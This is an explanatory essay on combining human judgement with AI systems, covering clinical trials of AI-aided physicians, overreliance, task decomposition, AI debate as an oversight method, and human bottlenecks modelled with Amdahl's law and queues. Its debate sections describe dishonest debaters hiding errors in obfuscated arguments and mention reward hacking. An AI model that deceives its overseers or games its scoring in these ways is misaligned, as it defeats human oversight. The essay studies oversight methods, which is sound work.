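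The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent). The physicians' final answer was right in 577 of those 644 (90 per cent) and in 31 of the 92 where CORA was wrong (34 per cent). They therefore got 67 decisions wrong that CORA had got right, and to match its accuracy they would have had to correct 67 of its 92 errors (73 per cent) instead of 31. These figures are close to the invented ones.

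| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (GPT-4) | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues (Llama 4) | 71% | 83% | 87.5% (calculated) |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In every row, the aided physicians scored between the other two, though in *From Tool to Teammate* the difference between the aided physicians and the AI could be due to chance.

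The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 pooled analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's score alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the papers barely overlap with those in the 2024 analysis, so this is close to an independent replication.

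### Overreliance and underreliance

People can misuse advice by accepting it when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). In the formula, overreliance lowers c and underreliance lowers a. Chanda and colleagues counted the two errors separately because average accuracy does not distinguish them. They included only decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's advice differed and one of them was right.

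When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 of 171 decisions. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48. The rates were almost equal (36 and 35 per cent), but underreliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers as overreliance because good advice was far more common than bad.

Bentegeac and colleagues also found underreliance to be the larger problem. Clinicians did not correct 93 of 178 wrong first answers after GPT-5 gave them a correct suggestion. The paper reports that wrong advice led them to change only one of 69 right first answers to a wrong one. But the 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so the rate among clinicians who received wrong advice may be higher.

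Overreliance can still be severe when the advice is bad. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them incorrect suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also cites a study in which recruiters read résumés less carefully and judged them less accurately when they had a better AI. A reviewer's correction rate may therefore fall as the machine improves, which would make the last rows of the first table too optimistic.

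When a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, accepting one percentage point more of its right advice raises accuracy as much as correcting nine percentage points more of its wrong advice. Telling people to trust the machine more would therefore raise their average accuracy, but only up to the machine's own 90 per cent, when they accept all its advice and contribute nothing. To exceed that, they have to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

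### The mixed record of explanations

Evidence is inconsistent on whether explanations help people spot bad advice, as they ought to if a bad recommendation comes with a visibly bad reason. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but this result comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate even with a visual explanation beside it, and another in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, though the explanations contained errors.

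In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were more likely to follow CORA's advice, whether right or wrong, when they thought its citations supported it. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted the advice 77 per cent of the time if they saw support and 34 per cent if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 35 per cent of the time if they saw support and 92 per cent if they did not.

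The last two figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Support was also not randomly assigned, so physicians who already found the advice convincing may have been readier to see support in the citation. On balance, support was a useful signal: where physicians saw it, they gained 93 correct answers and lost 15, and CORA was right more often when its citations supported its answer. But a citation can also convincingly support a wrong answer, which removes the doubt that would have kept the physician from accepting it.

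### Testing the remedies

A common remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. This helps a system that merges the answers later, but does much less for a person who then decides alone. Chanda and colleagues, Bentegeac and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues (in one of their designs) all had people answer first, yet both overreliance and underreliance persisted. In *From Tool to Teammate*, whether the clinician or the AI went first made only a 3-point difference. Writing an answer down may even make people more attached to it. Recording a first answer more clearly benefits the operator, who needs it to measure overreliance and underreliance.

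Prompts that force reflection are meant to stop people from accepting advice too quickly, for example by making them wait for it or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, though people liked them less. Such a prompt may also make people doubt good advice. If it raises the correction rate in the opening example from 40 to 60 per cent but lowers acceptance of right advice from 90 to 87 per cent, joint accuracy falls from 85 to 84.3 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggest a more specific prompt, in which the model points out findings that do not fit the diagnoses under consideration. This might help people tell good advice from bad instead of just making them warier, but their trial did not test it.

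There is little evidence that displaying a machine's uncertainty helps. Showing the machine's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled analysis. The chest X-ray program gave its predictions as probabilities, so the radiologists could see which ones were uncertain, but those were the ones that misled them. Withholding uncertain predictions might work better than displaying them. A language model's stated confidence may also be unreliable. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models reported 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right.

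Training might do more, but the evidence is thin. Agarwal and colleagues showed each radiologist 50 practice cases with the program's output, but the errors persisted. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians took a course in using AI and then scored 71 per cent with a language model, against 43 per cent without one. The benefit is large, but the trial compared physicians with and without the model, so it is unclear how much the course contributed.

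### Human-computer chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

Freestyle chess let teams use any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament in 2005 with three ordinary computers, against a field that included grandmasters with machines. Kasparov credited their method of querying the programs and comparing the results. The chess programs of the time had recognisable weaknesses, such as poor long-term planning in blocked positions, so a person who knew when to distrust them could improve a team's play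 considerably.

Then the engines improved. As m in the formula rose towards 1, an override became more likely to replace a good move with a worse one. The change was gradual, and human-computer teams reportedly still won more games than engines alone at an open event in 2014. Today, top correspondence chess players, who are allowed to use engines and have days for each move, draw nearly all their games. This suggests that human skill now makes little difference to the result, though it may also mean that well-played chess ends in a draw.

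Chess shows how human input loses value when the person has no information the machine lacks, which is less often the case in other work. A chess engine has all the relevant information about a position, and the rules never change during a game. In medicine, a patient may have left something out, and the guidelines may have changed last week.

### Whether the result holds outside the laboratory

Margondai and colleagues argue that unstructured human review of a stronger system subtracts value and gives false assurance. They cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people largely cannot provide that oversight. If that is right, an organisation that adds a reviewer to a strong system may get more errors while becoming more confident that someone is catching them.

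One reply is that laboratory tasks leave out context. A written case contains only what its author chose to include, and the machine and the physician read the same words. In practice, the physician may also know that a patient can't afford a drug or has stopped taking the last one. Goh and colleagues make this point about their own trial and warn against reading it as support for diagnosis without physicians. Clinical history, which is context of this kind, had a measurable benefit in the X-ray experiment. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies which found that language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

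Yet people do not always use additional information well. The radiologists who saw both the clinical history and the program's prediction gained no measurable benefit from the prediction. Wu and colleagues' study used cases from real medical records, including their gaps and distractions, and the aided physicians still scored below many of the AI systems. However, the physicians had no patient to question, so their scores could not reflect what they might have learned by asking.

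Participants in these experiments were also not accountable for their decisions. A physician who answers for the outcome may check more carefully than a volunteer, or may order unnecessary tests as self-protection. Apart from preventing errors, an organisation may legitimately want a reviewer who can explain a decision to the person it affects, even if decisions become somewhat less accurate.

Rare failures could change the balance more. In the opening example, the reviewer adds about 50 errors per 1,000 cases. Suppose one of the machine's 100 wrong answers would be disastrous, and the reviewer stops such answers 40 per cent of the time. Review is then worthwhile if a disaster is at least as bad as about 125 ordinary errors, which is easy to believe in medicine. A study of a few hundred decisions might contain no such case, so the experiments can't rule out this benefit of review.

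But the reviewer can cause disasters too. Even a 1 in 225 chance of disaster for each of the 90 right answers they spoil would cancel the benefit. The 40 per cent catch rate is also a guess, since few people have practice in spotting failures they have never seen. A reviewer who only looks for mistakes in what the machine wrote will also miss omissions, such as a test nobody ordered, which Wu and colleagues found made up more than 80 per cent of the AI systems' severe errors.

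## Dividing a problem into parts that people can handle

A reviewer who receives a finished answer has to judge all of it at once, including anything it leaves out. Decomposition gives people smaller jobs. Someone splits the question into parts, people or machines answer them, and someone combines the answers. To choose a site for a clinic, for example, one person might estimate how many patients live near each site while another checks the bus routes and a program compares rents. A fourth participant then weighs the results. Nobody has to hold the whole problem in mind, and the parts can proceed at the same time. But the final answer depends on how the question was split and how the answers were combined, as well as on each part.

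### Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) described an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent editing jobs to workers on Mechanical Turk. They found that about 30 per cent of what workers returned on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as correcting one misspelling in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, including one who replaced a single word with a string of ten synonyms.

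Find-Fix-Verify splits each job into three stages. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter, and the software keeps any passage that at least 20 per cent of them marked. Five workers then see each of these passages highlighted in its paragraph and either rewrite only that passage or vote to delete it. Finally, five new workers flag rewrites that contain mistakes or change the meaning, and the software drops any that a majority flagged.

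Finding mistakes and fixing them are separate tasks because a worker who does both will pick the easiest mistake. The split also lets the software compare several fixes for the same passage.

The system cut five test texts to 78–90 per cent of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. The three stages took a median of just under two minutes of work, plus 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. According to Kittur's commentary on the reprinted *Soylent* paper, the time to recruit a worker had fallen from minutes to seconds by 2015.

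The checking stage helped less than its name suggests. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The checkers removed 19 of those along with 15 good ones, which left 18 bad rewrites among 92. The share of bad rewrites therefore fell from 29 to 20 per cent. Checkers did better in a proofreading test where they only had to choose the best of several corrections. Although 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, the system fixed 29 of the 33 errors it had found. (It missed another 16 errors altogether.)

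Some of the remaining mistakes came from dividing the work. In one technical text, one worker cut a parenthesis and another cut the main phrase. Neither knew about the other's cut, and the results did not fit together.

### How errors compound

When each step builds on earlier ones, a single error can spoil the whole answer, whereas a bad rewrite in Soylent spoils only one sentence. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is pⁿ. For twenty steps that are each 95 per cent reliable, that is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

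One remedy is to get three independent answers to each step and take the majority. A step then succeeds if at least two of the three answers are right:

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, q is about 0.99275, and the chance that all twenty steps succeed rises to about 86 per cent (0.99275²⁰ ≈ 0.86). The labour triples, so if a step takes 6 minutes, the task needs six hours of work instead of two.

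The gain depends on people making different mistakes. The middle column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which something, such as an ambiguous instruction, misleads everyone on 2 steps in every 100, and people otherwise err independently about 3 times in 100.

| Answers per step | All errors independent | Some errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
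| 3 | 86% | 63% | 36% |
| 5 | 98% | 66% | 36% |

In the middle column, no number of voters can raise the figure above 67 per cent (0.98²⁰). Rewriting the ambiguous instruction would help more, because only the independent errors would remain. With three answers per step, all twenty steps would then succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

These figures don't account for the chance that a later worker notices an earlier mistake, so 36 per cent is somewhat pessimistic. But later workers can also build on a mistake. One of Soylent's proofreaders changed an essay to say that *Of Mice and Men* is a film, and anyone who worked only from that version would have had no reason to doubt it.

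### Consulting many assistants

Factored cognition is the idea that people could do complex thinking in small pieces, with each piece going to someone who sees little of the rest. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which uses this idea to train an AI system.

Suppose a person, H, has to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design that is too long for one person to take in. H asks a smaller question, perhaps about one component, and a copy of an AI assistant answers it. After several more such questions, H writes an overall answer. The assistant then learns to produce that overall answer directly. The improved assistant replaces the old one, and the process starts again with harder questions.

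At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only what H can answer alone. H can then combine those simple answers into slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. If H asks k questions each time and every round of training works perfectly, H's answer after d rounds can draw on the equivalent of

1 + k + k² + … + k^d

pieces of human work. With five questions each time and four rounds of training, that is 781 pieces, of which H does one. The person also supplies the goal. Nothing outside the system defines a good answer, so the standard comes from which questions H asks and how H combines the replies, and this usually involves values as well as facts.

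To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. In the published tests, this took tens of thousands of examples, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. But the tests used puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and a fixed algorithm took the place of H. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore do not show whether people can split up real problems.

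### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested part of this with people. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

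Each judge then saw only one step. Some judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim, and others judged whether the quotations supported one subclaim. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did. In all, Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, with about four steps in each full argument.

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false, and their median estimate was 50 per cent for both. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. A different rule gave 59 per cent, and rejecting every claim would have given 51 per cent.

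The rule that worked best rejected a step if, in effect, its most sceptical judge thought it less than 23 per cent likely to hold, so one judge could overrule the rest. A rule that used the median judge and a threshold of 75 per cent was right only 55 per cent of the time. Voting cannot correct an error that most voters share, and the judges tended to believe what they read, even when it was false.

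Ought also examined why particular arguments had misled the judges. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", and in context the reviewer meant immature adults. With S for the claim, q for the quotation and t for the full review, Ought described this kind of case as

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

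The claim looks likely from the quotation alone, but the full review makes it very unlikely. The second expert could not fit the evidence against the claim into a 200-character quotation because it was scattered through the review.

Judges also failed to notice missing evidence. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is absent. Overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed under one of Ought's rules. True claims also failed when no single quotation could prove them, as when a reviewer conveyed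 admiration over two paragraphs without stating it in any one sentence.

### Judging a debate

Ought's method needs people to judge every step. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and lead a human judge to the step that decides the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and a second, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the first system defends the function by tracing it line by line. The critic then disputes a line that uses a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version,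 without reading the rest of the code.

In theory, this needs remarkably little of the judge's attention. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to one that is wrong. If the calculation has s steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a calculation with about a million steps, that is 23 bits. Twenty identify the disputed step, and three give its two inputs and its claimed result. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so the critic never fails to find an error.

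### Early debates with human judges

Real critics often fail. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, in which people played the AI systems and argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within 10 minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when very able judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater evaded questions, steered attention away from weak points and reinterpreted vague statements as needed.

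The researchers responded with stricter rules. Each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim. Debaters could also question a "copy" of their opponent from an earlier round, who did not know how the argument had developed since. A teammate could play the copy. A dishonest debater therefore had to settle the details in advance or risk a contradiction.

These rules did not solve what Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing an error that neither side could find. Suppose a debater argues that a huge number is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so one of the two steps is false. But an opponent who could always tell which step is false would be able to factor the number, and for some numbers nobody can do that.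 The opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic could also say about a sound argument.

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed solution in which the critic gives each step a probability, and the author must show that one of them is too high or too low. In the example, the critic could give both steps 50 per cent. The author also does not know which step is false, so cannot show that 50 per cent is wrong for either step, and the argument fails.

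The drawback is that some sound arguments fail too. The guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions change little when the probabilities change slightly. A chain of twenty necessary steps is poorly suited to this. If the critic lowers the probability of each step from 99 to 95 per cent, and the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold falls from 82 to 36 per cent. An argument that rests on many overlapping software tests is better because it survives doubt about any one of them.

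Experiments with reading-comprehension questions had mixed results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found that showing people one human-written argument for each of two answers did not help them. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them. Michael, Mahdi and Rein (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found a benefit when human debaters could read a passage that the judge saw only in short quotations. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

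### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debaters on questions where people already had opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and showed them factual claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing references, and the judge could question both. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

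Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4 to 60.0). Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of single-adviser sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debates. Sceptics finished 4.7 points higher after debate than after a single adviser, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judges were better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335, though always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

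An adviser who is wrong half the time is a low standard of comparison. The published counts imply that judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it did not. For an adviser who is right with probability m, that gives

judge's accuracy = 0.84m + 0.37(1 − m)

People's score with an adviser passes the 70 per cent they reach with debate once the adviser is right about 70 per cent of the time. If people reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time, they would score about 79 per cent. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser may be unreliable or have reasons to mislead.

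*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger experiment from 2026, with 507 people across five conditions. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each making three short arguments. Judges who read a debate on their own improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while those who consulted a single adviser fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

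The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing. Going by the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 judges. Some of the rise may also be due to chance, because people who guess and happen to score 41 per cent the first time will tend to score closer to 50 if they guess again.

Combining judges helped more. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Confidence also helped indicate accuracy, as judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the sample.

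Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave inconsistent results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. An AI judge can still be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

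None of these experiments fully tested debate's main theoretical advantage. Judges in the two recent ones read or took part in the whole exchange, and no rule narrowed it to a single checkable step. The results may also get worse as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work in which debate did better than three other oversight tasks at a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the overseen system became stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the further risk that human judges may defer too readily to a system they think knows more than they do.

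### Context that no part contains

People who cannot judge the answer to a whole problem may still be able to answer narrower questions about it. The main objection to dividing the problem is that some reasoning depends on how the parts relate, and nobody sees this when each person has only one part. If 20 people each review one section of a contract, they can find every error within their sections and still miss that section 3 sets delivery for June while section 17 allows until August. Checking every pair of sections would require 190 comparisons, which would take 19 hours at 6 minutes each.

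Expertise raises a similar difficulty. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can often be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A dermatologist's suspicion about a mole may rest on thousands of earlier cases. If she has to justify it in small steps, she may give reasons that are easier to check but are not the ones that convinced her.

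People who work on parts can still see context beyond their part. Soylent's workers saw the whole paragraph around the passage they were editing, and in iterated amplification, the human can ask for more context after each answer. Asking helps when people know what to ask for, but the film-review judges did not suspect that anything was missing.

Ought proposed letting the second expert explain an objection in words instead of only quoting, and building larger arguments with simpler steps, but had not yet tried either. The first proposal seems well suited to the mistakes Ought found, since someone who has read everything could state that the evidence is missing. Larger arguments carry more risk. If each step is 95 per cent reliable, a four-step argument holds 81 per cent of the time and a twenty-step argument 36 per cent.

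Christiano and colleagues concede that treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than splitting it, but reply that their method splits problems only to produce training examples. The trained assistant may learn to consider the problem as a whole. But it learns from answers that people assembled from parts, so any context missing from those answers is also missing from its training.

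How much the objection matters depends on the problem. In a formal proof, each step follows from lines that anyone can point to, so a program can check it without knowing what the theorem is for. The contract is a harder case, but its sections mostly affect each other through dates, sums and defined terms. One person could list those and check only the pairs of sections that share one, which might mean 15 pairs and an hour and a half of work. A film review has no obvious equivalent of that list.

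## How human speed and attention limit the system

People slow a hybrid system because they take time to specify the work and check it, and because the work waits while they are busy or asleep. Splitting a contract review into 15 comparisons, for example, still leaves an hour and a half of reading, which faster machines don't shorten. Unlike specifying and checking, waiting uses no working hours, but it can take up most of the time between a question's arrival and its answer. Hiring another reviewer can greatly shorten the wait, though each check still takes as long.

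### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a computation that they can share. The same arithmetic applies when people do part of a job. If people do a share h of the original work at their usual pace, and machines do the rest k times as fast as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

If people do 10 per cent of the work and machines do the rest twenty times as fast, the overall speedup S is 1 / 0.145, or about 6.9. Doubling the machines' speed raises S to 8.2. S cannot exceed 10, however fast the machines are, because the human part still takes a tenth of the original time. If machines working at twenty times the original speed take over half of the human part, S is 10.3, which is more than infinitely fast machines could achieve with people still doing the full 10 per cent.

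The law assumes that the human part does not change. In practice, people also have to tell the machine what to do and check what it did, and the work may sit in a queue. The table shows how these additions affect a hypothetical ten-hour job.

| Arrangement | Human minutes | Machine minutes | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original job | 60 | 540 (at the old pace) | 0 | 600 | 1 |
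| Machine 20 times as fast | 60 | 27 | 0 | 87 | 6.9 |
| With 30 minutes of specifying and checking | 90 | 27 | 0 | 117 | 5.1 |
| With an hour's wait as well | 90 | 27 | 60 | 177 | 3.4 |
| Same, with an instant machine | 90 | 0 | 60 | 150 | 4.0 |

Estimates of time saved can easily leave out the work that using AI adds for people. Anthropic had its model Claude assess 100,000 conversations, and Claude estimated that AI cut the time for tasks averaging 1.4 hours by 80 per cent, which would leave about 17 minutes. This estimate excludes any time people spent checking the results outside the conversation. Another 17 minutes of checking would halve the speed-up from 5 times to 2.5 times.

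Amdahl's law also takes the amount of work as fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) compares it with Gustafson's law of 1988, which describes people using extra computing power to do more work in the same time. This does happen. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. A remark quoted by Fortune (2026) describes a hopeful case in which the 10 per cent of a job that people keep expands to fill their day and makes them ten times as productive. That can happen only if ten times as much of the work is worth doing, and if specifying and checking it take up no more than that 10 per cent.

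Tasks that AI cannot speed up similarly limit productivity gains across a whole economy. Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the estimate fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points when it also accounted for the tasks that AI cannot speed up.

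### Waiting for an expert

The two experts in the 1,000-question service have time for 160 cases a day, or 20 an hour. If the service sends them that many, a queue forms even though they have enough time on average, because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

In the simplest model of a queue, a single server takes cases in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the handling times vary at random (following an exponential distribution). If λ cases arrive per hour and the server can handle μ, the mean time from arrival to completion, in hours, is

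W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Treating the two experts as one server with μ = 20 gives the following times.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of the experts' time in use | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours |

Modelling the experts separately raises the wait from 15 to 17 minutes in the first row and barely changes it in the last. The wait grows so steeply because experts cannot use idle time to work on cases that have not yet arrived. If ten cases arrive together after a quiet half hour, the experts need spare time later to catch up, and at 99 per cent use they have hardly any.

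These are long-run averages, and at 19.8 arrivals an hour the wait would take many months of working days to reach five hours. At the full 20 an hour, it would never level off. If the experts started with an empty queue and carried unfinished cases over to the next morning, their backlog would average about 14 cases after one day and over 60 after twenty. If hard questions take 9 minutes each, the experts would fall about 21 cases further behind every day even at 16 arrivals an hour.

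The service can shorten waits by giving its experts more idle time. Sending them 128 cases a day instead of 160 reduces the mean time to 15 minutes. In the earlier example, the experts removed 36 errors a day from 160 cases. With 128 cases they would miss at most about 7 of those errors, provided the service drops the cases on which they help least. The service could instead add a third expert and keep sending all 160 cases, which would make the mean time about 9 minutes, including the 6 minutes of work. Each expert would then be idle for a third of the day, which a manager who watches utilisation may find hard to accept.

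Conductance, which measures a network's narrowest cut, sets a minimum time for information to reach a person. Even when the flow is well within the limit set by that cut, a queue adds delay because cases arrive at irregular intervals and take different amounts of time. If cases arrived exactly three minutes apart and each took exactly six minutes, two experts could answer all 160 and nobody would wait.

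### The novelty model

*The Novelty Bottleneck* replaces the fixed human share in Amdahl's law with an account of where the share comes from. Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. For a share ν of them, the agent cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. These are the novel decisions. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and divides the task into pieces the agent can handle, and Liang assumes that each of these takes a roughly constant amount of effort per decision. Total human effort is then

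H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the average costs per decision of verification, correction and decomposition. A better agent lowers these costs, but as long as any of the four terms stays above zero, a task twice as large takes twice the human effort.

Liang simulated four cases in which specifying a novel decision takes 1 unit of effort and correcting an error takes 2. The ordinary agent gets 95 per cent of routine decisions and 30 per cent of novel ones right. The better agent gets 99 per cent of routine decisions and 70 per cent of novel ones right, and catches 80 per cent of its own errors. The totals below match the simulation's, and the breakdown follows from its settings.

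| Case | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| 30% novel, better agent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

At 30 per cent novelty, the better agent cuts human effort by more than half, and nearly all of the remaining effort is specification. Further gains in accuracy would hardly reduce it. To reduce it further, the agent would have to learn to predict more of what the person wants, or the person would have to write down more conventions in advance so that fewer decisions counted as novel.

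One setting looks too harsh, because the ordinary agent still gets 70 per cent of novel decisions wrong after the person has spent effort specifying each one. If a clear instruction made novel decisions as easy for the agent as routine ones, effort per decision at 30 per cent novelty would be 0.45 instead of 0.84.

### Where the model is weak

Liang concedes that the linear growth is mostly assumed and that the simulations only illustrate it. The model's sharpest prediction is that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, once all four terms reach zero, stops growing, with no intermediate case. Liang calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong, and several of the assumptions behind it look doubtful.

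The model treats decisions as independent, but one instruction often settles many of them. "Follow the client's house style" settles thousands of points of spelling and layout, and works equally well for a report of ten pages or a thousand. Liang accepts that such hierarchies of decisions could make effort grow somewhat more slowly than the task.

The model also assumes that an agent learns nothing while it works. If the chance that the nth decision is novel were 1/n, a person would have to specify about 7 decisions in a task of 1,000 decisions and about 14 in a task of a million. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely reason the model would fail, but argues that no current system shows it, because agents add to their context during a task without changing their underlying abilities. But a correction that stays in the context can prevent the same question from coming up again,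 so the assumption is probably too strict for long tasks with repetitive choices.

To find every error in a machine's answers, a person has to check all of them or rely on something that does. Estimating the error rate requires checking only a random sample. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, a sample of 600 gives the rate to within about 2 percentage points, whether the machine produced ten thousand answers or a million.

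Liang also argues from reliability. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a person wants at least an 80 per cent chance that the agent gets from one checkpoint to the next without an error, the longest safe stretch is

k = log 0.8 / log p

steps, rounded down. This gives 4 steps at 95 per cent reliability, 22 at 99 per cent and 223 at 99.9 per cent. Liang concludes that checkpoints become rarer only slowly as agents improve, but the formula points the other way, since a tenfold cut in errors allows stretches about ten times as long. The number of checkpoints still grows in proportion to the task, but from a much lower base.

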